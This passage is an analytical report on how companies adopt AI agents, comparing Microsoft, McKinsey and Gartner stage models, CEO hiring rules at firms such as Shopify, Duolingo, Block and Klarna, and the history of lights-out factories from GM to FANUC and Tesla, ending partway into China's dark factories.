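Microsoft's *Becoming a Frontier Firm*, a guide for managers, describes how customer support could change in stages. At first, each support worker asks Microsoft's Copilot for help in a slightly different way. Later, an agent receives and sorts customers' requests and resolves the common ones. In the last phase, the company upgrades the agent to handle harder questions too, which leaves less for the staff to do.

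The guide also describes how agents gain authority over decisions. In the first phase, the organisation chart and everyone's authority stay the same. In the second, the company writes down which decisions an agent may make and when it must pass a case to a person. Microsoft suggests running a new agent alongside staff and comparing its decisions with theirs before giving it more freedom. By the third phase, agents would set prices, approve credit and schedule maintenance, and one manager could oversee hundreds of them using dashboards. That is far more than the 10 to 50 agents per person implied by McKinsey's estimate of what small teams can already supervise.

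The borders between the phases are vague. In one of the guide's examples for human-agent teams, a person must review any transaction above $10,000. In an example for agent-operated companies, an agent may approve expenses of up to $5,000 and must send anything larger to a manager. Judging only by the amounts in these illustrations, the less advanced company gives its agent more freedom. Microsoft adds that many companies will be in all three phases at once, and that a company that succeeds with one process can return to the first phase to start on another.

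### From phases to patterns of work

A year later, Microsoft's *How Frontier Firms are rebuilding the operating model* (2026) described four patterns of work, which it had first seen among software engineers. Suppose an employee has to produce a monthly sales report:

- An **author** writes the report and asks AI for help with a sentence or a chart.
- An **editor** tells AI what the report is for, then corrects and approves its draft.
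- A **director** writes a detailed brief and hands over the whole task, which AI completes in the background.
- An **orchestrator** designs a system in which several agents gather the figures and write the reports, and hears from them only when something unusual comes up.

Jared Spataro, who heads marketing for Microsoft's workplace AI, wrote that leaders should choose one of these patterns for each kind of work and should not aim to run all of it the orchestrator's way. The patterns are therefore not a sequence of stages, though they resemble one. A law firm might let agents sort incoming documents with little supervision while its lawyers continue to write the important letters themselves.

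This changes what it takes to be a Frontier Firm. In 2025 the term described companies moving toward having agents run whole processes. Microsoft now defines a Frontier Firm by how deliberately its leaders match human involvement to the work, so the law firm could qualify without handing any more work to agents. The older report already expected people to keep doing most of the work that depends on judgment or empathy, and Microsoft still expects people everywhere to do less of the step-by-step work. But it no longer presents agent-run processes as the eventual goal for all work.

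The new message may reflect the findings of Microsoft's survey of 20,000 people who use AI at work. Microsoft's *Agents, human agency, and the opportunity for every organization* (2026) argues that many workers are ready to change how they work but that their employers' targets and incentives still favour the old way. Only 13% said their employer rewards them for reinventing work with AI even if they miss their targets. Such companies probably need advice on next month's sales report more than a description of a distant final phase. The message also suits Microsoft commercially, because it charges for Copilot by the user and benefits when people stay involved in the work.

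### McKinsey's agentic organization

McKinsey published *The agentic organization* in September 2025. It covers the stages in less detail than Microsoft does and the end state in more, under five "pillars": business model, operating model, governance, workforce and culture, and technology and data.

The largest change is in the operating model. Most companies divide people into departments such as marketing or finance, each of which does its part of many processes. In McKinsey's version, a small team of people from several fields owns one process from start to finish and supervises the agents that carry it out. In a bank, for example, one agent might suggest houses to a customer while another works out a mortgage offer. Others would check the deal against the bank's policies, complete the contract and pay out the loan. The team would include generalists who direct the agents and mortgage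 specialists who handle exceptions. Front-line staff would spend less time on computer systems and more with customers.

McKinsey tells companies to start by rebuilding one or two areas of the business around agents, because adding agents to an old process keeps its delays and handoffs. It expects the amount of supervision people can provide to limit how far companies can go with agents.

The article also estimates that 89% of organisations today are in the industrial age, 9% are in the digital age, with teams built around products or platforms, and 1% work as decentralised networks. McKinsey does not explain where these figures come from. The 1% is not a count of agentic organisations, since a company can leave decisions to a network of independent teams without using agents.

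McKinsey itself says the new kind of company has mostly not arrived. In *AI is everywhere. The agentic organization isn’t—yet*, a podcast interview, senior partner Alexis Krivkovich says more than 80% of companies see no effect on profits from their investments in AI. Krivkovich thinks it is too early to know what final shape organisations will take, and says most are "still pretty far away" from organising themselves around small teams that form and re-form as the work changes.

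One of Krivkovich's examples shows how a loose definition can make a company look more advanced. McKinsey helped the American Arbitration Association, which settles disputes outside court, train agents on closed cases. The agents put together a timeline, review both sides and propose a decision, and a person then considers whether to agree. Krivkovich calls this working above the loop, but a person who reviews every decision is in the loop, like the clerk who approves each payment.

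### Gartner's dated forecasts

Gartner puts dates on its stages. In August 2025, Gartner (2025) forecast how agents would spread through business software:

| By the end of | Stage | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Assistants in every application | Most business applications have one |
| 2026 | Agents for specific tasks | 40% of applications include them, up from less than 5% |
| 2027 | Agents that work together inside one application | A third of agent projects combine agents with different skills |
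| 2028 | Networks of agents across applications | A third of user activity moves from the applications themselves to agents |
| 2029 | Agents that employees create on demand | At least half of office workers learn to use, govern or create agents |

These stages describe software, and a company can own advanced software that hardly anyone uses. Gartner's forecast for 2026 is 40% in the headline but "up to 40%" in the text below it, which would still be true if the real share were 10%.

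Gartner (2026) uses the term "autonomous business" for companies as a whole, and defines it as a strategy in which self-learning agents and "machine customers" (software that buys things) make decisions and act on them. In its survey of 469 chief executives and other senior leaders, 54% said their organisations had automated only specific tasks. Only 13% expected to still be at that level by the end of 2028, while 32% expected AI to be assisting people's decisions by then and 27% expected their organisations to be operating "primarily without human intervention".

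That last group, more than a quarter of the executives, expects to reach within about three years a state that Gartner itself describes more cautiously and expects later. Gartner wrote in May 2026 that autonomous business "does not mean humanless business" and that people would still guide and govern the systems. It expects the shift to gather speed over the next 5 to 15 years, according to the Chinese edition of its business quarterly for the second quarter of 2026.

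The managers who would have to install the agents were even more cautious, perhaps because they would be responsible for agents nobody checks. In mid-2025, Gartner surveyed 360 people in charge of business applications at companies with at least 250 employees. Three-quarters were testing, installing or using some form of agent, but only 15% were considering agents that need no human oversight. The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap between 27% and 15% is only suggestive.

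Gartner also rates organisations with its AI Maturity Model, which uses seven questions to place each one on a scale from level 1, "planning/beginning", to level 5, "leadership". In a survey that Gartner published in June 2025, the high-maturity group averaged 4.2 to 4.5 and the low-maturity group 1.6 to 2.2. The model covers AI in general, so a company could score well by using AI for sales forecasts and fraud detection while people still make every decision.

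### The models side by side

| Model | Stages | What moves a company up | What people do at the top | Date | Way back down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2025 | 3 phases | Giving agents more work and clear limits on what they may decide | Set direction for agents that run whole processes | Every organisation on the way by 2027–2030 | None described |
| Microsoft, 2026 | 4 patterns | Leaders choose a pattern for each kind of work | Design systems of agents and deal with exceptions | None | Choose a pattern with more human involvement |
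| McKinsey, agentic organization | 5 pillars, no fixed stages | Rebuilding whole processes, one or two areas first | Supervise agents, handle exceptions, deal with customers | None | Experiments that the company can reverse |
| Gartner, agents in software | 5 stages | New software features and shared technical standards | Use, govern and create agents | One stage a year, 2025–2029 | None described |
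| Gartner, autonomous business | No fixed number | Investment in skills, roles and ways of working | Guide and govern autonomous systems | Faster change over 5–15 years | None described |
| Gartner, AI maturity | 5 levels | Higher scores on seven questions | Level 5 means "leadership" in AI generally | None | A lower score next time |

Most of the models give little attention to how a company would return to an earlier stage. Krivkovich gives it the most, advising companies to use "two-way doors" and pull back when an experiment fails. That is easy in the first month of a trial, when the clerks who used to do the work are still employed, but harder once they have left. Krivkovich recognizes part of this problem, noting that a company that stops hiring junior software engineers will be short of experienced ones ten years later. It would then need experienced engineers both to supervise the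 agents and to take the work back.

### How many companies have reached the top

Estimates vary widely because each firm counts something different. In Microsoft's 2025 survey, 844 of 9,037 business leaders, about 9%, worked at Frontier Firms. To qualify, a leader had to report that the company used AI throughout the organisation, was advanced in its use, already had agents or similar tools and planned to use more. The leader also had to believe that agents were key to earning a return on AI, so a company that used agents just as heavily would not count if its leader was sceptical.

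Microsoft's choice of respondents weakens its evidence that Frontier Firms do better. Microsoft reports that 71% of leaders at these firms called their company thriving, compared with 39% of workers worldwide. But it selected those leaders partly for their optimism about agents, and it compared them with workers in general rather than with other leaders.

Not all of these companies had reached the final phase. Microsoft's guide says that most of those that have are young companies built around AI, and fewer are large businesses that have remade themselves. The guide's measures for the first phase include the share of a team that uses Copilot habitually. For the last phase, it lists measures that Microsoft might use in future, such as the share of teams whose leaders manage agents.

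In 2026 Microsoft put 19% of AI users in a "Frontier" group, meaning that they scored clearly above the median both for their own skill with AI and for their employer's support. This figure counts people, not companies, so it does not mean that the share of Frontier Firms had doubled. Everyone in the survey already used AI at work. Because the test compares respondents with one another, the share could stay at 19% even if every company doubled its use of agents. The share also depends on how far above the median counts as "clearly" above it. The two scores are moderately correlated (0.55), so if both followed a bell curve, about 34% of people would be above both medians.

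McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) judges companies by the results they get from AI. It surveyed 1,719 people in May and June, and counts an organisation as a high performer if it gets "significant" value from AI and at least 5% of its operating profit comes from AI. About 6% qualified, the same as in 2025, even though companies were doing much more with agents. The share using agents at scale in at least one part of the business rose from 27% to 40% among organisations with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue, but stayed at 22% among smaller ones. Across all sizes, no more than 12% used agents at scale in any single function, such as IT or marketing, so very few can be close to running the whole company with agents.

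Gartner's figures are even lower. Its *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* (2026) reports that only 17% of organisations had deployed agents, and places the technology at the "Peak of Inflated Expectations", the point where Gartner thinks excitement most exceeds results. In September 2026, Gartner added that 22% of organisations had spread AI of any kind across several business units or adopted an AI-first approach. About 11% did not know what their function had spent on AI the year before.

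### Whether the stages work as forecasts

The evidence behind the models comes mainly from surveys, and their results can differ widely. In early 2025, 46% of leaders told Microsoft that their companies were using agents to automate whole processes. Gartner found that only 17% of organisations had deployed any agents. The samples differ, but many of Microsoft's respondents probably also used the word "agent" loosely. Gartner uses the term "agentwashing" for describing simple assistants as agents.

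McKinsey relies more on its work with clients, most of whom it does not name. One bank, for instance, cut the time and effort of modernising its old computer systems by "up to 50 percent". Such cases show that a process can change a great deal, but a consultancy has little reason to publish projects that failed. Microsoft also has data from its own products, and reports that the number of active agents in its office software grew 15-fold in a year, and 18-fold in large companies. An agent counts as active if, at least once in 28 days, somebody uses it or it finishes a task by itself. The growth is real, but the count does not measure how much work agents do, so one that summarises a meeting each month counts as much as one that runs a warehouse.

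Some of the predictions would be hard to prove wrong. In 2025 Microsoft expected every organisation to be "on their journey" to becoming a Frontier Firm within two to five years, which could arguably describe a company that had only bought a few Copilot licences. McKinsey gives no date by which any share of companies should be agentic, so slow adoption in any given year would not contradict its prediction.

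Gartner makes forecasts that are easier to prove wrong. In April 2026, it forecast that by 2028 more than half of businesses would stop paying for copilots and similar assistants and would favour software sold with a commitment to results. It also expects companies to spend $376.3 billion on agent software in 2027, up from $206.5 billion in 2026.

Tinkoff and colleagues found that 32% of their respondents in 2025 expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce over the following year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. The pattern was the same among the 552 people who answered both surveys, so a change in who took part does not explain it. This year 39% expect a reduction. If they overestimate by the same proportion, about 17% will see one. Gartner's 27% also consists of executives' expectations, which is a good reason to discount it.

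A defender of stage models could reply that they are planning aids and should not be judged as predictions. Much of the advice is useful even to a company that never reaches the last stage. If the company with the $45,000 invoice had run its agent alongside its clerks, as Microsoft recommends, it might have noticed that the clerks sent such invoices to procurement while the agent accepted them. Microsoft's four patterns work best for planning because they help a manager decide about one task without assuming where the company will end up.

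But the firms also use their stage models to urge customers to move quickly. McKinsey tells organisations to move "as quickly as possible" or risk being left behind, and Microsoft wrote in 2025 that "the time for pilots alone has passed". The best available evidence that companies do better by following this advice is that nearly three-quarters of the high performers in McKinsey's survey had fundamentally redesigned their workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. There were only 92 high performers, however, and a survey like this cannot separate cause from effect. A company that was already well run may have found it easier both to redesign its work and to make money from AI.

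## Chief executives who require proof that AI cannot do a job before hiring

Under a stage model, each company decides when work should pass from people to AI. Some chief executives have tied that decision to hiring, so it comes up whenever a manager wants another employee. The best-known example is the AI-first memo that Tobi Lütke sent to Shopify's staff in late March 2025, according to Fortune (2025). He posted it publicly in April because somebody was leaking it.

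### How Shopify's rule works

In Shopify's memo, chief executive Tobi Lütke writes that teams "must demonstrate why they cannot get what they want done using AI" before asking for more headcount or resources. He also asks what a team's area would look like if autonomous agents already worked there.

Suppose ten people answer shopkeepers' questions about sales tax, and their manager wants to hire an eleventh. Ordinarily, the manager would show that questions are piling up and that another salary is worth paying. Under Lütke's rule, the manager also has to explain why AI can't answer the extra questions, which probably means trying it and recording where it failed. The memo doesn't specify who judges this evidence, how long a trial should last or how good the AI's answers have to be, so an executive who wants to save money could apply the rule very differently from one who wants a bigger department.

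The memo also adds questions about AI use to the forms employees use to review their own and their colleagues' performance. According to Podcast Digest's *Tobi Lütke*, a summary of a May 2026 interview, Lütke said that Shopify also compares engineers who were equally good before one of them took up AI, and records the difference in their impact in the review. An internal website shows each employee's AI use and how it ranks within their department.

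The colleagues' ratings seem to have mattered less than Shopify's asking for them. Southern (2026) reports in *Shopify CEO* that Lütke now says the answers "didn't matter" but that such a question can give a company a reputation to live up to.

### How the other messages compare

| Company | Date | Condition for a new post | What the message said about jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopify | March 2025 | The team shows why AI cannot do the work | No cuts announced |
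| Duolingo | April 2025 | The team cannot automate more of its work | Contractors gradually lose work that AI can handle |
| Fiverr | April 2025 | Staff first learn to do more with what they have | AI is "coming for your jobs" |
| Amazon | June 2025 | None | Fewer office staff within a few years |
| Block | February 2026 | None | More than 4,000 of about 10,000 jobs cut |

Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, came closest to copying Shopify. Chief executive Luis von Ahn's memo, which Willison (2025) quotes, also made AI use part of hiring and performance reviews. Von Ahn was unusually open about the risk to quality. In the longer extract in BusinessGhana's *Duolingo will replace contract workers with AI*, he says he would rather accept "occasional small hits on quality" than move slowly and miss the moment.

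Micha Kaufman, chief executive of the online freelance marketplace Fiverr, told staff in a memo that it made no sense to hire more people before they had learned to do more with what they had (Fortune, 2025). ITPro's *‘AI is coming for your jobs. It’s coming for my job too’* describes the memo mainly as a warning to learn new skills. Unlike most employers, Fiverr could gain when other companies leave posts empty, because they may buy the same work from freelancers.

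In a message Amazon published, Andy Jassy forecast that the company would need fewer people for some current jobs and more for others, and that its corporate workforce would shrink overall. He advised employees to attend training, experiment with AI and work out how to "get more done with scrappier teams", but he set no condition for hiring.

On 26 February 2026, Jack Dorsey announced imminent layoffs at Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, that would cut it from "over 10,000 people to just under 6,000" (quoted in HODL FM). Dorsey later explained that Block's leaders had arrived at the number by asking how few people could keep the service running, then how few could satisfy regulators, and finally how few could meet the company's promises to investors and rebuild it around AI (Fortune, 2026). Lütke requires teams to justify each new post, and Dorsey's exercise in effect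 applied that requirement to every post Block already had.

By 2026 some employers preferred rewarding AI use to setting conditions on hiring. Munis (2026) reports in *‘I’m not going to force you’* that the marketing software company Omnisend planned raises of 2% to 4% for outstanding AI users, judged partly on how much time and money they saved and how many colleagues adopted their methods. At Meta, employees ran a leaderboard of the 250 people who used the most AI. Omnisend's test is better because an employee can climb a usage leaderboard by giving AI pointless work.

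### Why the executives think the pressure is necessary

Lütke had already invited everyone at Shopify to experiment with AI in the summer of 2024, but he later decided that this had been "too much of a suggestion". His memo argues that using AI well takes a lot of practice and that many people give up after one disappointing answer. A team that can easily hire another person has little reason to persist. Munis cites a survey by WalkMe, a subsidiary of SAP, in which more than a third of employees had skipped AI for some tasks because it would interrupt their work or take longer. Lütke could say they gave up too early, but some of them may have been right that using AI would take longer.

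Competition is another reason. Lütke compares Shopify to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where runners must keep running to stay in place. He argues that if the company grows by 20–40% a year, each employee has to improve by at least that much to remain good enough for the job. American Banker's *Block's AI-driven staff purge comes with a warning* reports that Dorsey predicted other companies would reach the same conclusion as Block. An executive who believes this will not want to be the last to act, but memos like these can spread the belief before anyone has shown that the smaller companies do better.

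The executives can also argue that slower hiring is kinder than layoffs. If a fifth of employees leave each year and the company replaces none of them, it shrinks by 36% in two years without dismissing anyone. The remaining staff also have time to learn the tools before they have to depend on them. In remarks quoted by NewsX, Dorsey rejected the gradual route, arguing that repeated rounds of cuts are "destructive to morale, to focus, and to the trust" of customers and shareholders. But that argument doesn't apply to leaving posts empty. A stronger objection is that a hiring freeze shifts the harm from employees to people outside the company, such as graduates looking for a first job.

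### What happened at the five companies

Shopify's headcount has barely changed. The company reported about 8,300 employees at the end of 2023 and 8,100 at the end of 2024, before the memo, in its annual reports. 20VC's *Shopify's Tobi Lütke on How AI is a Scapegoat for Mass Layoffs* (2026) put the number at over 8,000 in May 2026, with AI generating more than half of the company's code. A fast-growing company would normally have hired more, so the rule may have prevented many hires. But Shopify was growing without adding staff before Lütke introduced the rule, so it is hard to say how many.

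Lütke has since shifted from complaining about too little AI use to complaining about careless use. *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he described "slop grenades", AI-written emails and code that employees send each other without reading them first. These save the sender time but take up the time of the colleague who has to review them.

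Duolingo retreated in stages. In May 2025, after users threatened to delete the app, von Ahn wrote that he did not see AI as replacing employees and that the company was hiring "at the same speed as before", according to Fortune (2025). In August he blamed himself for giving too little context. He also expected each person to accomplish more, "rather than having fewer people", according to Tech.co's *Duolingo CEO Now Stating AI Won’t Replace Full Time Employees*. Duolingo says it has never laid off a full-time employee, but that does not cover the contractors, who the memo had said would lose work.

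In April 2026 von Ahn said that Duolingo had also stopped judging employees on their AI use. Some had asked whether the company wanted them to use AI for its own sake, and he concluded that it was pushing a tool that did not always fit the job. A month later he said that if Duolingo needed 1,000 stories for language learners, about 20% of what AI produced would be "pure slop". Somebody would therefore have to read all 1,000 to find the 200 or so bad ones.

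Kaufman soon followed his warning with a more optimistic post about AI and work, which Calcalist's *AI is coming for your job—but that’s a good thing* called a marked change in tone. But in September 2025 Fiverr announced that it would lay off about 250 people, roughly 30% of its staff, to become an "AI-first" company, even though it had told employees to do more before it hired anyone else.

Amazon had cut 27,000 jobs before Jassy's message (Edwards, 2025, *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy says AI will probably mean fewer jobs*). It announced about 14,000 more corporate cuts in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. The total fits Jassy's forecast, but he said the October round was about culture and not really driven by AI, at least not yet.

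Block had already been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). Less than three weeks before Dorsey criticised repeated rounds of cuts, Mascarenhas and Mason's *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (2026) reported that Block was warning hundreds of employees that they might lose their jobs.

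Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, denied that the company was correcting earlier overhiring. She pointed to gross profit per employee, which was about $1 million in 2025 and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets, according to Fortune (2026). Most of that increase would come from having fewer employees. Dividing the same profit among 6,000 people instead of 10,000 raises the figure by two-thirds, so gross profit has to grow by only 20% for the figure to reach $2 million. The figure would be almost as high if the departed employees had been doing useful work whose absence customers had not yet noticed.

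### Klarna's hiring freeze and its return to human agents

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, stopped hiring altogether around the end of 2023 instead of asking its teams for proof that AI could not do a job. In early 2024 it launched a customer service assistant that it said could do the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna later suggested that AI could help it cut its staff by more than half (Fisher, 2025, *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service*).

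IBTimes UK's *Klarna Slashed 40% of its Staff for AI* reports that Klarna's workforce fell by 22% and that the company said it had saved $10 million on marketing by using AI for translation, artwork and data analysis. By early 2025, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski was saying that AI could already do all the jobs that people do.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost when organising customer service and had ended up with "lower quality". Klarna began a trial in which people logged in from home to answer customers, choosing their hours as Uber drivers do. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Siemiatkowski hoped these workers would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna used through outside contractors. He wanted customers to know that they could always reach a person.

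Klarna kept its AI strategy, although many headlines treated this as the end of it. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was "very much still AI-first" and still would not replace employees who left, apart from the freelance agents. About a week after the Bloomberg interview, Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz (2025) that the headlines were wrong and that Klarna was giving more tasks to AI. *Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service* (Davis, 2025) reports that in June he presented human service as something for VIP customers. ITPro took his remarks to mean that no mass rehiring would follow.

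Siemiatkowski also said in May 2025 that Klarna's workforce had shrunk by about 40%, partly because of AI and partly because the company did not replace people who left, as 新浪网's *瑞典金融科技公司Klarna：AI帮助公司员工人数缩减40%* (2026) reports. Klarna's share prospectus lists 5,527 employees at the end of 2022 and 3,422 at the end of 2024, a fall of 38%. That period begins more than a year before Klarna launched the assistant, so the assistant cannot explain the whole decline.

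The payroll also leaves out the outsourced agents, who did much of the work that the assistant took over. Klarna's headcount would therefore stay the same if it replaced hundreds of them or brought freelancers back. The 40% and 700-agent figures measure largely different things, although news reports often combine them into one story about AI replacing Klarna's staff.

Klarna's experience supports a fairly narrow conclusion: AI could handle a large volume of customer questions, but the company decided it had cut human service too far. It could correct that mistake cheaply because it could quickly find and train new customer service agents.

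### Where the burden of proof falls

Managers who want to hire have always had to show that the work is worth a salary. Lütke's rule also requires them to show that AI cannot do the work, which is harder to prove. If a trial fails, the AI may be unable to do the job, or the team may have used it badly. Lütke's remark about people who give up after one prompt encourages the second explanation, so a team with a real need could have to keep trying for months. The rule can also allow unnecessary hires, because a manager who wants a bigger team has an incentive to run a half-hearted trial.

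A fairer comparison would count the full cost of both options, including checking. Suppose a new employee would cost $80,000 a year and AI can draft the same work for $5,000. If four colleagues each spend five hours a week correcting the drafts, the AI option also takes up half of a full-time employee's hours. The hiring request does not include that time, and the colleagues may not belong to the team that submitted the request.

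A survey described by Osmonbekov suggests that poor AI output commonly creates extra work. BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab asked 962 American office workers about "workslop", AI output that looks finished but needs repair. More than half admitted sending it, and it was more common where employers encouraged AI use. About 38% had received it, and they estimated that repairs took them 3.4 hours a month. In a company of 10,000 people, that would equal the hours of about 80 full-time employees. This is less than 1% of the workforce, so AI could still save time overall, but the estimate covers only work recipients recognised as bad.

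Neither Lütke's rule nor the measures listed in von Ahn's memo require a team to name who will check the AI's work. Dorsey's question about regulators comes closest to doing so. The omission matters more as AI gets faster. 自由時報's *Shopify執行長稱「程式設計師」時代已結束 AI讓多年開發工程縮短至一個週末* (2026) reports that AI now writes code faster than people can review it, and that Lütke thinks the job of typing code line by line is over.

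Duolingo has tried to solve this by automating part of the checking. *Teaching Engineers, Trusting AI* (Deitke, 2026) describes how the company combined training for its engineers with a program that estimates the risk of each code change. The typical wait before a change joined the main code fell from 18 hours to 12, without an increase in defects. This seems a sensible use of AI, but it works best for software, where tests reveal many mistakes quickly. A wrong answer about sales tax may go unnoticed until the tax office contacts the shopkeeper.

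Forrester's *What You Can Learn From Shopify’s CEO’s Memo On Workforce AI* supports Lütke's advice to share what people learn but recommends "judicious, not reflexive" use of AI. A hiring rule could apply that recommendation by requiring evidence from both sides. The manager would show why the work needs a person, and anyone who wants to leave the post unfilled would show that AI does the work well enough and that someone has time to check its output.

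### Whether a company can reverse the rule

Defenders can reply that a hiring rule is one of the easiest policies to undo, because the company can advertise the post next month if AI does the job poorly. Duolingo dropped its AI measure from performance reviews within a year, and Klarna started recruiting customer service agents again while keeping its freeze elsewhere. Block's cuts are harder to reverse, since many of the 4,000 people it cut will have found other jobs and taken their knowledge of its systems with them.

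This is a good argument for trying the rule for a year, particularly in work that newcomers can learn in weeks. It is weaker for skills that take years to develop. McKinsey's Krivkovich, for example, expects companies that stop hiring junior engineers to run short of experienced ones. Such a company could hire experienced people from rivals, unless the rivals had followed the same rule.

The company also has to notice that something has gone wrong. Duolingo's users complained in public, and Klarna's chief executive could see that service had suffered. An unfilled job rarely produces such a clear signal. The remaining employees may cover for it by working longer or checking less, and the AI trial that justified not hiring will still look like a success.

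## Factories that run without people

Manufacturers were trying to run workplaces without people long before anyone sold AI agents. A lights-out factory is a plant, or part of one, that runs for long periods with no workers on the floor. Some have run successfully for decades, and others have failed at great expense. The reasons they succeeded or failed help in judging which office work AI agents could take over.

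### From one night shift to a whole plant

The simplest version is an unattended shift, where people work during the day and leave the machines running at night. In 1985 the Kentucky plant of Mazak, a machinery maker, ran with nobody inside from midnight to 8 a.m., according to the Los Angeles Times' *Employees Exit but Work Goes On*. If a machine had a fault it could not correct, it shut down until morning.

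Fabco-Air, a Florida company that makes air-powered machine parts, has run many of its metal-cutting machines unattended at night and on weekends for about two decades. Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023) describes the routine. During the day, employees set up each machine and check that it makes good parts. Feeders then supply enough metal bar for the night or the weekend. A robot collects the finished parts and passes them to cameras that measure them. If a tool breaks, the system can stop the machine or set the bad parts aside. In the early years, an automatic phone call woke an employee, who had to drive in and restart the machine. Operators now check an app and decide whether the fault is worth the trip.

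An unattended production line carries a product through several steps without workers. *Smart manufacturing brings about AI-native factories in China* (闫, 2026) describes one that makes an air conditioner every seven seconds at a Guangzhou plant owned by the electronics company TCL. Many people can still work in the same building, supplying and repairing the unattended line or working on other lines.

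An ore-processing plant owned by the Chinese steelmaker Ansteel comes close to running with nobody on the floor. According to *探访“黑灯工厂* (武 and 洪, 2026), robots inspect and clean the plant, but staff still control the whole process from a centre two kilometres away.

Unattended shifts are much more common than unattended plants because the risk of a fault that needs a person rises with the number of machines and the time they run. If a machine has a 1% chance of such a fault each hour, it will get through an eight-hour night without one about 92% of the time. If 20 such machines form a line and any fault stops all of them, the line will get through the night only about 20% of the time. A single machine left alone for 30 days would almost certainly stop.

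### The post-war idea and General Motors

Engineers at Ford coined the word "automation" in 1946 for equipment that moved parts between machines without workers carrying them. Rough Type's *Dawn of the automatic age* links the enthusiasm that followed to the strikes of those years. Fortune magazine pointed out in 1946 that machines never ask for higher wages. The mathematician Norbert Wiener predicted factories "substantially without employees" in a 1949 essay, which Afflictor's *If We Can Do Anything In A Clear And Intelligible Way* reprints in part. He thought a machine could do roughly anything people could do in a clear and intelligible way, which excluded work that nobody could fully explain.

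General Motors made the most expensive attempt. Roger Smith, who became chairman in 1981, wanted to catch up with Japanese carmakers by replacing costly labour with robots. The Tuck School of Business's *GM and the Great Automation Solution* puts the cost of the plan, which also covered new models, at $40–45 billion. GM had 302 robots in 1980 and aimed for 14,000 by the end of the decade, according to Weber's *GM Centennial* (2008).

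GM's showpiece was the Hamtramck car plant in Detroit, which opened in 1985. Even there, GM planned to employ 4,500 workers alongside 260 robots, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Poletown Becomes Just a Memory* (1985). IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* describes robots that painted each other instead of the cars, and lines that stood still for hours while technicians fixed the software. According to a University of Texas project page, the monitoring computers produced more data than workers had time to read, so the workers adjusted the robots too late. Plant manager Larry Tibbitts said that simply removing the unproven technology improved production.

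GM came closer to a true lights-out factory at Saginaw, Michigan, where its $52 million Vanguard plant made axles. GM planned to have 42 hourly workers on two shifts and none on a third. By 1988 the metal-cutting machines were fully running, but the assembly area had barely reached the testing stage, according to *'Learning laboratory' aims to perfect automation concepts* (Kochan, 1988). Vanguard never ran lights-out, and GM closed it in 1992.

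The best evidence about what went wrong comes from a factory GM shared with Toyota in Fremont, California. It used relatively little new technology, yet The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* reported in 1986 that it had the highest productivity and quality of any GM plant in the country. More than three-quarters of its workers had worked at the same site under GM, when it had the company's highest assembly costs. Toyota had changed how they worked, while Smith had been trying to replace workers with machines.

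Robert Lutz, a former executive at several carmakers, thought GM had also overestimated the savings. It cut production workers but then needed technicians, who cost more, and machines so expensive that they had to run constantly to pay for themselves.

### FANUC's robots that build robots

The Japanese company FANUC makes factory robots and machine tool controllers, and uses its own robots to build more robots. A report quoted by BLDGBLOG (2010) says that a visitor might see four people on a factory floor as big as a football field. Machine Design repeats an estimate that the factory builds 50 robots a day and can run unattended for up to 30 days.

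FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* makes the more modest claim that the company's machining factories can run unmanned for long hours, "including nights and weekends". Elsewhere, workers and robots assemble heavy parts together. The 30-day figure may be right for some machines, but it does not describe the whole complex.

Even FANUC needed years to reach this level of automation. Its *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* describes a factory that has made metal cabinets since 2000. Robots did all the cutting, bending, welding and painting, but small stoppages kept interrupting the work. In a second building, opened in 2011, engineers changed the layout, used storage between machines to reduce waiting and gave the robots cameras. In a third building, they added inspections to catch defects. When FANUC renewed the first building in 2022, its goal was to run for long hours "with minimal staff".

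FANUC probably succeeded where GM failed partly because FANUC automated a simple product, one building at a time. FANUC also designs the cabinet, the robots and the factory, so its engineers can change whichever one is causing a problem.

### Tesla's excessive automation

Tesla chief executive Elon Musk expected robots to put the company ahead of older carmakers in producing the Model 3, its first mass-market car, although Tesla did not plan an empty factory. Bloomberg's *Musk Tips Tesla Cap to Humans After Robots Undercut Model 3* reports that he was still boasting about the expected advantage less than a year before he changed his mind.

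Tesla hoped to build 5,000 cars a week in 2018, but in the first quarter it missed even an interim target of 2,500 a week. Musk told CBS that the robots had slowed production. According to SupplyChainBrain, he described a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts" that did not work and that Tesla had removed. In April 2018 he called the excessive automation "my mistake" and added that "humans are underrated", as Korosec (2018) reported in *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits ‘Humans Are Underrated’*.

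*Tesla's problem*, an analysis from the business school IMD, attributes the trouble to Tesla's neglect of adaptability. A robot that follows fixed steps can fail when a cable is slightly out of place, whereas a worker just moves it. Another reason, Musk said in remarks quoted by GeekWire, was that the company had put too much new technology into the car. Tesla was therefore trying to perfect a new product and a new way of making it at the same time, much as GM had.

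### China's dark factories

In China, lights-out plants are usually called "dark factories", and the best known is Xiaomi's phone plant in Changping, Beijing. It opened in 2024, cost 2.4 billion yuan (about $330 million) and has 11 phone lines. Phones are a harder test than axles because, as SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* points out, they are small and fiddly and have to look perfect.

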